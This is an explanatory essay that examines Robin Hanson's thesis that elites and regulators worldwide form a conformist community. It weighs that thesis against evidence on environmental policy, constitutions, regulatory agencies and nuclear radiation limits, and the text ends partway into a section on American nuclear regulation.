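# Is global integration producing a world community of regulators?

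## What is the claim about a world community of regulators?

Many countries have similar rules on matters that each could decide alone. Almost all forbid the sale of kidneys, and their aviation authorities certify aircraft to much the same standards. Political scientists call the growth of such similarity policy convergence and have traced it to treaties, the influence of large markets, shared problems and imitation. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives a social explanation. He thinks regulators everywhere belong to one community, which takes its lead from a wider community of elites. In his view, regulators keep their rules close to their community's consensus because they would lose standing or be blamed if they deviated.

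The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines a world government as the union of all humankind under one common political authority. Hanson's community differs because no office issues its decisions and no court enforces them.

### The puzzle

Hanson published the idea in 2020 in *The World Forager Elite*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had just written about J. Storrs Hall's book *Where's My Flying Car?*, which blames the stagnation of nuclear power and aviation on changing American attitudes and the regulation that followed. Hanson thought this explanation incomplete because the world has many dozens of competing countries. If American regulators give up a useful technology, any rival that permits it gains an advantage. Other governments should therefore have become more eager to try the stalled technologies, but most did not.

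Hanson found the same pattern in other fields. Citing the economist Thomas Hazlett, he says that the United States began with something close to private property in radio frequencies, that Herbert Hoover replaced it with government control, and that nearly every other country copied that control and kept it for decades. He also cites human cloning, which many people had expected China to permit, and the laws that obstruct prediction markets, where people bet on future events. These cases show that convergence happens in some fields, but he picked them because they fit the pattern, so a broader sample would be needed to know whether convergence is usual.

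### From elite talk to national rules

The argument in the Overcoming Bias post has roughly five steps:

1. Elites in different countries talk to one another, and on matters they care about they arrive at a shared opinion.
2. Specialists take part in the conversation, but elites often overrule them, or choose the dissenting specialists whose advice they prefer.
3. National authorities then come under pressure to adopt the shared opinion.
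4. Regulators who depart from what most other regulators do will be "blamed far more for failures" than those who conform.
5. Rules therefore stay alike across countries until elites change their minds, at which point most countries change their rules together.

Much of the argument depends on the fourth step, which concerns blame. Suppose a drug agency approves a medicine on the same terms as forty other agencies, and the medicine harms people. Its officials can defend themselves by pointing to the other forty, which they couldn't do if they had approved it alone. This holds even if they have never met a foreign colleague and don't care about elite opinion, since the blame can come from their own newspapers and legislature. Fear of blame could therefore produce similar rules without a world community, so evidence that regulators fear blame only partly supports Hanson's claim. His stronger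 version requires that foreign peers, or elites who identify with them, do some of the punishing.

Hanson anticipates the objection that regulators everywhere have simply found the best policy. He first replies that the usual policies are not obviously right on close inspection, and often look obviously wrong. This will persuade only readers who share his low opinion of the rules; someone who thinks aircraft regulation is sound will see nothing to explain. His second reply is that independent discovery of the best policy poorly explains cases where many authorities change course at once without strong new evidence, as he says they did on pandemic policy in early 2020. This argument is better because one can check the dates of the rule changes and of the evidence without first judging the rules.

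### The comparison with forager bands

The post's title comes from an analogy with foragers, who live by hunting and gathering in small bands. According to Hanson, a band dealt with a problem by gossiping about it until a consensus formed. Everyone then went along, because anyone who refused would lose status. The band had no formal rules, and every member seemed to have an equal say, but the more prestigious members had far more influence. Hanson sees the same combination in world elites. They have no central command and often call their decision-making democratic, but influence among them is very unequal.

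He also doubts that the description would have fitted the world centuries ago, even within smaller regions. He thinks people drifted back towards forager habits as they became richer and felt safer. In his account, the world wars interrupted this drift, and it resumed with a jump in the decades after 1945. He suggests this helps explain a large change in attitudes around 1970. This history is the most speculative part of the post, and he gives no data for it.

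One weakness of the analogy is that members of a band see one another every day and notice at once when somebody defects, while a regulator may know little about how an agency in a distant country enforces its rules. People can punish only the deviations they notice, so if gossip and reputation do sustain shared rules, they should do so best where deviations are conspicuous, such as when a country legalizes a market in organs, and less well in the details of inspection and enforcement.

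Hanson uses the model to predict that policy should vary far more over time than between countries. A given rule should usually differ more within one country across several decades than between two countries in the same year. He makes a related point about the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose without seeming absurd. If elites everywhere share one conversation, the world's window will be hardly wider than a single country's.

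This prediction is testable, but its success would not settle much. New technology and evidence reach most countries within a few years of one another, so governments that judged each rule purely on its results would also differ more between decades than between neighbours. In a less noticed part of the post, Hanson allows that very prestigious experts, such as physicists, can get their way, especially on subjects elites care little about, but says that elite opinion takes over once a subject stirs moral feelings. If he is right, agreement across borders should follow shifts in elite opinion on morally charged subjects and the views of specialists on dull technical ones, which is a better test of the explanations.

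Hanson has a stake in the matter because he has spent much of his career promoting prediction markets and other experiments in how institutions decide, and he regards the elite consensus as an obstacle to them. He complains that the world tries far too few policies to learn which work best. One can accept either his description of how rules spread or this complaint without accepting the other.

### How the claim has changed

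Hanson restated the claim in June 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Robin Hanson*. He said the world has very similar rules for the electromagnetic spectrum, medical experiments, pandemic policy, nuclear power and aircraft. He argued that elites' opinions converge because they meet at places like Davos and want each other's respect. He described the result as "something like global governance, but without a global center". He dated this community to the last half century and expected it to strengthen world institutions slowly, while watching for any single power that might corrupt them. He said many people will come to like this future, but that he would advise against it.

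He also applies the claim too broadly. His examples in the interview include the joint response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and campaigns on global warming and poverty. Governments pursue these efforts openly, through alliances and negotiations, so these examples are weak evidence that regulators conform to one another without being asked.

Hanson adds the example of organ sales in an April 2024 interview, which The Jim Rutt Show published as *Transcript of EP 235*. He says that Iran alone permits any sale of organs, and that bioethicists keep meeting to discuss how to make it stop. He is also more specific about what ties regulators together, saying that they trained at the same elite universities, go to the same meetings and take their holidays in the same places. He recalls members of the Brazilian elite telling him that Brazilians have a distinctive culture the world should value,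 then assuring him that they personally would fit into any global organization.

Rutt, the host, objected that large differences remain. Islamic and Western countries disagree about the roles of men and women and about religion and the state, and China has its own economic and political system. Hanson replied that China differs in many domains but not in most, citing genetic engineering. People he knew had long predicted that China, without Christian scruples, would use it aggressively to have more intelligent children. Rutt pointed out that Chinese research continues, and Hanson answered that it has not led to widespread use. Rutt described norms as layered, with some shared by the whole world, others by a civilization, and others by a single nation, and Hanson did not dispute this. The remaining claim is narrower than the one in the 2020 post, and the dispute is now about which rules belong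 to which layer.

Hanson answers this in a later interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. He suggests that every kind of behaviour has a scale at which other people will tolerate variation, which may be the family, the firm, the city or the nation. For legal and moral matters on which people feel strongly that nobody should act differently, the scale may be the whole world, and organ sales are again his example. In 1700, he says, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely self-sufficient peasant cultures. Nation-building merged them into one or two hundred national cultures, and in the last century elites formed a single culture on top of those. Hanson concedes that the count depends on how one weighs different aspects of culture, and that a fair count today might give ten cultures instead of one. The difference matters for a theory of regulation because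 ten separate elite cultures could sustain ten sets of rules.

One of the 2020 examples has since weakened. Ivan introduces Hanson by mentioning the recent success of Polymarket and Kalshi, which run public prediction markets. If other countries now hurry to permit such markets, that would fit a model in which rules move together, but a split among them would not.

Hanson's most recent treatment of regulation, *Why Excess Regulation?* (June 2026), focuses instead on national communities. He argues that states merged local cultures into national ones because they needed popular support for wars, and that people who feel part of one community like to meddle in each other's behaviour, as foragers did. This explains why governments regulate so much, but not why they regulate alike, because each nation could regulate in its own way.

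### Other explanations for the same facts

Hanson concedes some rival explanations in the Overcoming Bias post. Nuclear power is close to nuclear weapons, so the major powers may have pressed other countries about how they pursued it. Nuclear power and aviation also require advanced skills and large scale, which limits how many countries could take their own path. The economist John Nye pointed out to him that only a few countries can pursue a new technology in its early years. Those countries set the first standards, and when others can pursue it later, their cautious regulators hesitate to defy rules already in wide use.

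The concession to Nye is larger than it may seem, because the fear of deviating remains part of the explanation but elites do not. A rule could then spread across the world because it came first, without any discussion at Davos or elsewhere, and remain in place even after elite opinion had changed.

One reader of the post objected by asking who the elites in aviation are supposed to be. If they are veteran pilots and crash investigators, this reader was glad of their influence, and added that the powerful airlines resist regulation rather than demand it. In this reader's account, rules come from accidents, after which bereaved families and their lawyers demand action and politicians act so that the same thing never happens again. Another objection was that most industries drift towards best practice, much as unrelated species evolve similar bodies. Somebody replied that evolution works only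 because unfit animals fail to reproduce. Governments that regulate too little suffer for it when there is a catastrophe, but it is hard to name anything that reliably punishes them for regulating too much.

Together, the readers' points offer a serious alternative to conformity as an explanation. If disasters push countries toward strict rules and nothing pushes back, countries could all end up with strict rules without paying attention to each other. Rules would then tighten after accidents and rarely loosen. Under conformity, rules could move in either direction, and a wave of countries might relax a rule because others had, so cases of deregulation are especially useful for telling the two explanations apart.

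### Two older theories

Sociologists were studying how alike states are long before Hanson. John Meyer of Stanford University and his colleagues began to develop world society theory in the 1970s. They noticed that new states organized themselves in much the same way, with similar constitutions and school systems, despite very different needs and histories. They concluded that states copy models of a proper state from a shared world culture. International organizations and campaigning groups carry these models from country to country. Critics say the theory makes this process look too smooth and neglects what local people do with a borrowed model. Meyer thinks states copy a model mainly because it seems natural and legitimate, while Hanson thinks regulators may privately doubt a rule but keep it out of fear.

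The other predecessor comes from international relations. In 1974 Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described how parts of different governments deal directly with one another, without close control from their leaders. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, built on this idea in *A New World Order* (2004). She argued that regulators, judges and legislators now work with their foreign counterparts in networks that do a good part of the world's governing. Bank supervisors, for example, meet in the Basel Committee to agree on how much capital banks should hold. Slaughter's networks have known members and hold meetings that a researcher can count. In her account regulators are largely in charge, while in Hanson's they follow a broader elite that is much harder to identify.

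### Terms

Several words for similar rules have distinct meanings, and the argument depends on keeping them apart.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy convergence | National rules become more similar over time, whatever the cause | Country after country came to require seat belts in cars |
| Harmonization | Countries agree on a common rule, by treaty or shared standard | Passports follow one format, so that machines at any border can read them |
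| Diffusion | One country's adoption of a rule makes adoption by others more likely | Ireland bans smoking in pubs, and campaigners abroad cite it to win a ban at home |
| Decoupling | A gap separates the rule on paper from the rule a country enforces | The law requires motorcycle helmets, and the police ignore bare heads |
| Soft law | Written international standards that do not legally bind states | The World Health Organization publishes guidelines for safe drinking water |

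Rules can diffuse between countries for several reasons. Learning means adopting a rule because it had good results elsewhere. Emulation means copying it because respected countries have it, without evidence that it works. Conformity, the reason in Hanson's claim, means adopting it because deviating would bring blame or a loss of standing, whatever the rule's merits.

### Five claims in one

Hanson presents his thesis as a single idea, but it contains five claims, and the evidence may support some of them and not others.

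1. National rules have converged. This fails in any field where countries differ as much as they did fifty years ago, and it is doubtful where similar statutes hide very different enforcement.
2. They have converged more than shared problems explain. Metal fatigue is the same in every country, so some similarity in aircraft rules needs no social explanation. Rules for which several workable designs exist give a better test.
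3. Conformity is the cause. Learning, emulation, treaties and the pressure of powerful states or markets can each produce the same map of similar rules. To tell them apart one has to know why officials acted, or find cases in which the explanations predict different things.
4. The community is worldwide. Regulators might conform closely to their neighbours, or to countries with a similar culture, and care little about the rest. Rules would then grow more alike within regions while the regions grew apart.
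5. Growing integration produced it. Here the order of events matters: contact among elites should increase first and similarity afterwards. Many states took over their legal codes from the empires that once ruled them, and similarity of that kind is older than the community Hanson describes.

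## How is convergence measured, and what do broad comparisons show?

Political scientists mostly use three measures of convergence among national rules, and these can give different results for the same countries and rules.

The simplest measure is the adoption rate, the share of countries that have a given rule. If 7 of 24 countries limit the lead in petrol, the rate is 29%. The rate does not capture what the rule requires or whether anyone obeys it, so a country that outlaws insider trading but never prosecutes anyone counts as an adopter. A rising rate also does not always mean that countries are becoming more alike. If it rises from zero to 50%, countries that were alike in lacking the rule are now evenly divided between those that have it and those that do not.

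For rules that set a number, such as a pollution limit or a tax rate, researchers often use the coefficient of variation (CV). This is the standard deviation of the national figures divided by their average:

CV = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / N ] ÷ x̄

Here N is the number of countries, xᵢ is the figure in country i, and x̄ is the average. A falling CV means convergence. Suppose three countries allow 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 grams of lead per litre of petrol. The average is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.16, and the CV is about 0.41. If all three then cut their limits by three quarters, to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the gap between the strictest and the laxest shrinks from 0.4 grams to 0.1. The CV is still 0.41, because it measures spread relative to the average. In any field where standards tighten everywhere, the absolute gap between countries can therefore shrink without the CV falling.

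The last measure compares countries in pairs. A researcher scores how similar each pair's rules are and averages the scores. Twenty-four countries form 276 pairs (24 × 23 ÷ 2). The advantage of this measure is that the researcher can test which pairs converged fastest, for instance those that trade heavily or those that signed the same treaties.

### Environmental policy in 24 countries

In *Environmental Policy Convergence* (2008), Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer applied all three measures to 40 environmental policies, from limits on car exhaust to soil protection and eco-labels, in 24 industrialized countries. They asked experts in each country what rules it had in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, and checked the answers against existing databases. They recorded which policies governments had adopted, but did not try to measure enforcement or the state of the environment.

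Their score for each pair of countries has 89 items. Two countries can match on having each of the 40 policies, on using the same type of instrument (such as a tax or an emission limit) for 28 of them, and on the numerical setting for 21. Settings earn part of a point according to how close the two numbers are.

| | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adoption rate | 11% | 26% | 46% | 78% |
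| Pair similarity, all items | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Pair similarity, having the policy | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Pair similarity, type of instrument | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pair similarity, numerical settings | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Average CV of the settings | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Governments came to agree on what to regulate far more than on how strictly. In 2000, the average pair of governments scored 0.65 for having the same policies but only 0.33 for how similar their settings were. Convergence looks even weaker when measured by the coefficient of variation, which rose in the 1970s and barely fell afterwards.

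The two measures of settings disagree mainly because one gives a pair of countries a score of zero when either lacks the rule. That score rises as rules spread, even if the limits themselves get no closer. We can roughly correct for this using the adoption rates. For the 21 policies with settings, both countries in a pair had the policy about 42% of the time in 1990 and about 73% in 2000. Among pairs in which both had it, the similarity of the settings therefore rose only from about 0.40 to 0.45.

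The CV can also mislead in the opposite direction. For limits on carbon monoxide from cars, it rose from 0.30 in 1980 to 1.03 in 1990, then fell to 0.27 in 2000. Holzinger and colleagues attribute the rise to a few outlying countries. But the average limit was also falling. A follow-up paper, *Is There Convergence of National Environmental Policies?* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer 2009), puts it at about 31 grams per kilometre in 1980, 7 in 1990 and 3 in 2000. Multiplying these averages by the CVs gives a standard deviation of roughly 9 grams in 1980, 7.5 in 1990 and less than 1 in 2000. In grams, the limits drew closer in both decades, even though the CV more than tripled in the first.

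The very low similarity of 0.04 in 1970 reflects a less obvious choice by Holzinger and colleagues, who counted two countries as dissimilar when neither had a policy because there was nothing to compare. That is reasonable for a study of how policies spread. Hanson's puzzle, however, is why governments everywhere do the same thing, and governments that all lack a policy are also alike. If shared absence counts as agreement, the adoption rates imply that an average pair agreed on about 84% of the 40 policies in 1970, 67% in 1990 and 73% in 2000. By this measure, countries were more alike in 1970, when few had adopted these policies, than in 2000. Agreement fell as some countries adopted policies early, then partly recovered as most of the others followed.

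The United States did not follow this trend. It had 4 of the policies in 1970 and 13 in 1980, when the average country had about 10. It added none in the 1980s and only 4 in the 1990s, and its total of 17 in 2000 was the lowest of the 24 countries. Denmark went from 1 to 39 between 1970 and 2000. The list includes several policies that the European Union (EU) promoted, such as eco-audits for companies, so the United States might have scored higher on a list drawn up by an American. Still, whatever led the other countries to converge was too weak to make the most powerful country in the group keep pace.

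### Treaties, contact and trade

Holzinger and colleagues then examined why some pairs of countries converged faster than others. For each pair and each decade, they calculated how many percentage points its similarity had risen, which gave 828 observations. They used regressions to find which features of a pair predicted a larger rise, holding constant factors such as income, culture, energy use and how alike the two countries already were.

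Harmonization had a clear effect. In the full model, pairs of EU members converged by about 3 points more per decade than other pairs, although this estimate is statistically significant only by a loose standard. The evidence is firmer for 34 other international organizations and treaties, which the researchers weighted by how far each could bind its members. Pairs one standard deviation above the average in this weighted shared membership converged by about 4 points more.

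They found an effect of similar size for what they call transnational communication. Their index records how many of 35 international institutions two countries both belonged to, how long they had been members, and how much contact each institution involved. A score one standard deviation higher on this index was associated with about 3.6 more points of convergence.

Trade had no detectable effect. A well-known theory predicts that countries competing for business will undercut one another's standards until all are equally lax. The risk should be greatest for rules on production processes, such as limits on factory emissions, because they raise a firm's costs wherever it sells. Holzinger and colleagues tracked every change in 17 numerical limits from 1970 to 2005 and found that 865 of 918 changes (94%) were toward stricter limits. That count is inflated because it includes limits that a country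 introduced for the first time, but limits on factories tightened as well as those on cars and fuel. Governments may have foreseen the risk of undercutting and agreed on common standards to prevent it. Competition would then have contributed to the treaties, but its effect would appear in the regression as an effect of the treaties alone.

Only the result for communication bears on a community of regulators, and it is weaker than it first looks. The index records shared memberships in organizations, not actual communication between officials, and countries that share many memberships may resemble each other in ways the regression leaves out. The results by type of policy also raise doubts. If contact among officials can replace law, its effect should be easiest to see where no binding international standard exists. For those policies the estimate was small and statistically indistinguishable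 from zero, while for policies with a binding standard it was more than twice as large. Holzinger and colleagues suggest that binding EU rules attracted attention abroad and that countries outside the EU copied them. This is plausible, since Norway and Switzerland often followed EU legislation, but if so, contact among officials spread policies that had begun as binding law.

Contact also had more influence on broad policies than on details. Countries with more contact were more likely to adopt the same policies, but the numerical levels they set were, if anything, slightly less similar. This fits the idea that discussion across borders is about which problems deserve a law, while each country's officials and industries settle the levels.

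Convergence also occurred without legal obligation. The average adoption rate of policies with no binding international standard rose from 11% in 1970 to 70% in 2000. For example, limits on the heavy metals that factories may discharge into rivers and lakes converged and became stricter, although no treaty or EU law required them. Holzinger and colleagues attribute this largely to officials exchanging information while the EU was preparing a common water policy. Hungary, which was not yet an EU member, copied Germany's standards.

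Knill, Holzinger and Arts write in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a book from the same project, that lagging countries raised their standards partly because they feared being blamed as "pollution havens". This is close to Hanson's mechanism, with foreign disapproval as the punishment. But they also say that their design could establish only that communication mattered, not how it worked. The results therefore can't show whether countries were learning, emulating or conforming. The fear of blame is their interpretation of the pattern, and a country that had learned from its neighbours' success would produce the same numbers.

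Eastern Europe offers more direct evidence that reputation mattered, but also shows how little it could achieve. According to Holzinger and colleagues, most countries there set extremely strict legal limits for some kinds of pollution to look good, but did not enforce them. In the 1990s some replaced these with limits they could meet, which explains some of the few changes toward laxer standards. The new limits were weaker on paper but may have protected the environment better. Knill and colleagues warn that the same incentive persists. A lagging government gains standing by adopting a strict law and saves its industry money by not enforcing it. If foreign peers mostly see the law and not the inspections, conformity should produce strict laws that are not enforced.

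### A mostly European sample

Of the 24 countries, 21 are European. The others are the United States, Mexico and Japan. So 210 of the 276 pairs are between European countries, and only three are between non-European ones. The sample includes no countries from Africa or South America, and it leaves out China and India.

Hanson set out to explain similarity that no higher authority requires, but by 2000, 14 of the 24 countries belonged to the EU, whose laws override national ones, and five formerly communist countries were negotiating to join. EU membership doesn't explain all of the similarity, because pairs of EU members scored 0.64 in 2000 and the average for all pairs was 0.56, which implies about 0.52 for pairs with at least one country outside the EU. But many of those outside countries were candidates for membership or close neighbours, so the study can't distinguish a worldwide community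 of regulators from a European one with a few distant members. The American figures support the European interpretation. Mexico went from having one of the policies in 1980 to 28 in 2000, which supports the worldwide interpretation, though the researchers link this to the economic and political changes the country was going through.

### Does policy vary more over time than between countries?

Hanson's model predicts that a rule will differ more between decades than between countries. Bans on leaded petrol are a convenient example, because only a minority of countries had them at first and eventually every country did.

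A country scores 1 if it limits lead in petrol and 0 if it does not. If a share p of countries has the rule in a given year, the variance between countries that year is p(1 − p). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when half the countries have the rule, and zero when all or none do.

| Year | Share with the rule (p) | Variance between countries, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 29.2% | 0.207 |
| 1980 | 70.8% | 0.207 |
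| 1990 | 91.7% | 0.076 |
| 2000 | 100% | 0.000 |

The variance between countries, which is the average of the last column, is about 0.122. The variance over time, measured as the variance of the four yearly shares around their mean, is about 0.075. The two add up to the total variance of 0.197, so about 62% of it lies between countries, which appears to contradict Hanson.

The answer depends heavily on which years are included. Using only 1970 and 2000 lowers the share between countries to 45%, while leaving out 1970 raises it to 86%. Adding an earlier year in which no country had the rule lowers it to 40%. Countries differ most while a rule is spreading, so place looks more important relative to time in a short window around the transition than in a long one.

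This calculation is also a harder test than the one Hanson set. The variance of the yearly shares measures only how the average moves, whereas his prediction is about how much a single country changes. If no country dropped its limit once it had one, a randomly chosen country will have the rule in one of two randomly chosen years but not the other about 39% of the time, while two randomly chosen countries will differ in the same year about 26% of the time. The prediction holds in this form, and the two tests give different results because countries acted in different decades. A country that acts late differs from those that acted earlier until it catches up, and then it changes itself, so late action adds to both kinds of variation.

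Scoring the rule as a yes or no also hides much of the change over time. Holzinger and colleagues report that the average limit, among countries that had one, fell from 0.78 grams per litre in 1970 to 0.06 in 2000. But this rule is a favourable case for Hanson because it became universal. Only half the countries ever promoted refillable drink containers, and differences between countries have lasted for policies like that.

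### Constitutions and regulatory agencies

A larger dataset includes nearly every country, though it covers constitutions. In *The Evolution and Ideology of Global Constitutionalism*, the legal scholars Law and Versteeg (2011) recorded which of 60 provisions, most of them rights, appeared in each of the 729 constitutions that 188 countries had between 1946 and 2006.

Judged by adoption rates alone, the world's constitutions appeared to be converging. The average constitution contained 19 of 56 substantive rights in 1946 and 33 in 2006. The share of constitutions that included women's rights rose from 35% to 91%, and the share that gave courts the power to strike down unconstitutional laws rose from 25% to 82%.

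Yet the average similarity between pairs of constitutions fell slightly, from 0.377 to 0.352. Law and Versteeg scored each pair with a correlation that runs from −1, when two constitutions make opposite choices on every provision, to 1, when they match on all of them. Unlike the environmental score, it counts two constitutions as agreeing when both leave out a right. It also discounts the agreement that would arise just because both documents are long. Two constitutions that each picked 30 of the 60 provisions at random would agree on about half of them, and two that each picked 45 would agree on about 63%, but the expected correlation is zero in both cases. Constitutions can therefore share more rights without scoring as more similar. The set of countries also changed as colonies became independent, so the fall need not mean that the older states' constitutions became less alike.

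Law and Versteeg find that two characteristics account for 90% of the variation in which rights constitutions contain. The first is how many rights a constitution lists. The second is its position on a scale from libertarian constitutions, which mainly protect people from arrest and punishment by the state, to statist ones, which give the state duties such as providing education and welfare. The share of constitutions near the middle of this scale fell from more than 40% in 1946 to about 20% in 2006. Law and Versteeg conclude that constitutions are dividing into two families, and that constitutions within each family are growing more alike while the two families grow further apart.

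These families cut across regions. Countries with English-style common law tend to have libertarian constitutions, even after accounting for region. Many former British colonies in Africa and the Caribbean received a standard bill of rights from Britain at independence, so some of the similarity within the libertarian family comes from British rule. The statist family includes both Luxembourg and North Korea, whose constitutions each promise workers a right to rest, so the families clearly reflect what constitutions promise rather than how governments behave.

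Law and Versteeg think that countries whose international recognition is insecure have the strongest reason to write such promises to please outsiders. They cite Taiwan, where members of the constitutional court said in confidential interviews that they consider how their decisions will look abroad, though only as a distant concern. The interviews provide evidence of conformity from officials' own accounts, which the environmental regressions could not, but Taiwan's position is unusual.

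Law later revised this picture in *Constitutional Archetypes*, which finds three basic ways in which constitutions describe the state. Two of them, the liberal and the statist, resemble the earlier families. The third, which he calls universalist, bases a state's legitimacy on a global legal order, and he finds that it is the newest and most common. The earlier work measures which rights constitutions list, while the later one measures how they justify the state, so constitutions might well share a global language of justification and still differ on what the state owes its citizens.

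Constitutions are also some distance from what regulators decide, and data on regulatory agencies come closer to Hanson's subject. *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies* (Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín) records when 48 countries created autonomous agencies in 15 sectors between 1966 and 2007. An autonomous agency supervises an industry with some independence from ministers. The paper describes it as having become the "appropriate model" of governance across countries and sectors, a phrase that recalls world society theory. *Regulation in the Age of Globalization* (Gilardi, Jordana and Levi-Faur, 2006), an earlier comparison of 36 countries and seven sectors, also found that governments had widely transferred authority from politicians and ministries to such agencies.

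The model can reach a country by more than one route. A government that creates an energy regulator may be copying energy regulators abroad or extending a form it already uses at home for telecommunications. Only the first involves foreign peers. The working paper *The Global Diffusion of Regulatory Agencies* (2009) distinguishes four channels of transfer and finds that their roles change as the model spreads. It argues that earlier theories overemphasized the national side of the process.

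Agencies matter to Hanson's claim because they give regulators in different countries obvious counterparts to meet and compare themselves with. But these datasets record only whether an agency exists, and the environmental study found that countries can share a policy while differing widely in its settings. Similarly, two telecommunications regulators with the same legal form might set very different rules. It is also unclear whether the model spread evenly across the world. Fernández Marín and Jordana (2015), in *The emergence of regulatory regionalism*, found that regulatory agencies had spread very successfully within regions in recent decades, as one would expect if governments watch their neighbours more closely than the rest of the world.

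## Do countries regulate nuclear power alike?

Regulators of nuclear power, one of Hanson's examples, write many of their requirements as numbers, so we can compare countries more closely than by counting agencies. Countries agree closely on the principles for protecting people from radiation, but less on the specific limits. They differ widely in how they approve reactors and in whether they want them at all.

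### Two shared ideas about radiation

Specialists measure a person's radiation dose in millisieverts (mSv). Studies of atomic bomb survivors show that above about 100 mSv, the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose. Below that, researchers can't separate the effect of radiation from chance and other causes. Most regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk stays proportional to the dose all the way down to zero.

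If every dose of radiation carries some risk, an operator who stays just under the legal limit could still reduce that risk. Regulators therefore tell operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which means reducing them further as long as the benefit justifies the cost. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, recommended an early version of this principle in 1959 and now calls it optimization. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) lists optimization as one of three principles, alongside dose limits and justification, the rule that any exposure should do more good than harm.

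An example shows how the two ideas work together. On the linear model, a dose of 1,000 mSv adds about five percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of cancer, so each millisievert adds 0.00005. Suppose a repair at a power station gives 20 workers 5 mSv each:

expected extra cancers = 20 × 5 × 0.00005 = 0.005

Shielding that halved these doses would prevent 0.0025 cancers. If the shielding cost $10,000, the operator would pay $4 million per cancer prevented, which many governments would think reasonable. Few would think so if it cost $1 million, or $400 million per cancer prevented. But if doses under 10 mSv were harmless, the shielding would prevent no cancers and would not be worth buying.

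Evidence from workers can hardly show which assumption is right. If 20,000 workers each received 5 mSv, the model predicts five extra cancers. About one in five Americans die of solid cancers, which would mean about 4,000 deaths among these workers, and chance alone could easily move that total by 50 in either direction.

### From recommendation to national law

The ICRP has no legal authority, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and other international bodies regularly turn its recommendations into standards, which governments write into law. The ICRP draws on reviews of the science, including those of a United Nations committee on radiation. When it revised its advice in 1990, the UN agencies concerned "promptly followed" with reviews of their own standards, according to Gonzalez, then a deputy director of nuclear safety at the IAEA. After the ICRP revised its advice again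 in 2007, the IAEA's board approved new standards in September 2011. *International basic safety standards protecting people and the environment* says they took account of both the new advice and the UN committee's findings.

The ICRP used to recommend a dose limit for workers of 50 mSv a year. In 1990 it lowered the limit to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. ORSIF's *International Framework Comparison* sets the resulting rules side by side.

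| Limit for workers | ICRP and IAEA | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 20 mSv a year on average, at most 50 in one year | 20 mSv a year, or 100 over five years | 50 mSv a year |
| Lens of the eye | 20 mSv a year on average | 20 mSv a year, or 100 over five years | 150 mSv a year |
| Skin | 500 mSv a year | 500 mSv a year | 500 mSv a year |
| Unborn child of a worker | 1 mSv after she declares the pregnancy | 1 mSv after she declares the pregnancy | 5 mSv over the whole pregnancy |

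The United States has chosen to remain the exception. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recounts the history in its proposal for new rules, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). In 1991 the NRC adopted most of the ICRP's 1977 recommendations but declined the new limit for workers, citing its own experience as a regulator. In 2008 its staff recommended aligning its rules with the ICRP's latest advice. In 2012 the commissioners who run the agency agreed to update the methods for calculating doses but refused to work towards a lower limit for workers. When the NRC asked for public comment in 2014, most replies opposed the revision, largely because people doubted that the safety benefits were worth the cost. The NRC abandoned the effort in 2016.

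This history supports part of Hanson's account. The staff, whose profession is international, wanted to align with the rest of the world, while the commissioners and most of the commenters put domestic costs first. But the United States, which has the most reactors, has departed from the international limit for 35 years without any obvious punishment, and the European Union adopted the lower limit despite the American example. On radiation doses, other countries seem to follow a committee of specialists more than they follow the most powerful regulator.

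Their reasons for following it are harder to establish. A small country can't easily run its own studies of cancer at low doses, so adopting a respected committee's conclusions may be sensible. Doing so also protects officials from blame. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model, which included proposals to double the worker limit and remove ALARA. The petitioners argued that low doses are good for people. The NRC refused partly because no authoritative scientific body, national or international, supported basing rules on that idea. Officials could have given this reason because they trusted the experts or because they were afraid to stand alone.

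### What the treaty requires

Some of the similarity comes from binding law. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), the main treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations, requires its members to license and inspect their plants, enforce the terms of the licences, and keep the regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. If members can't bring an old plant up to standard, they should plan to close it as soon as practically possible. Article 15 also requires them to follow ALARA, keeping radiation exposures as low as reasonably achievable and below national dose limits.

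The treaty leaves those limits and the design of reactors to each country. Its preamble commits members to principles rather than "detailed safety standards". The details are in the IAEA's own standards, which are soft law. They bind the IAEA and states in the operations it assists, but other states can adopt as much of them as they like. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the treaty that would have tightened the requirements for new and existing plants. The members could not agree on it, and in 2015 they issued a nonbinding declaration instead.

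Members enforce the treaty mainly by reviewing one another. Each writes a report on its own safety measures, and the others question it at meetings no more than three years apart. If two countries disagree, the treaty requires them only to consult. A government with a poor record therefore has little to fear from the treaty except embarrassment in front of its peers, which is the kind of punishment Hanson has in mind. But the members keep their debates confidential, so outsiders can't easily find out how harshly they criticize one another or whether any member changes a rule as a result.

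### Did American rules shape reactors everywhere?

A reader commenting on an essay about nuclear regulation in the Roots of Progress newsletter raises a smaller version of Hanson's puzzle. If American regulation made nuclear power too expensive, why didn't companies build reactors just across the border in Mexico and sell the electricity to the United States?

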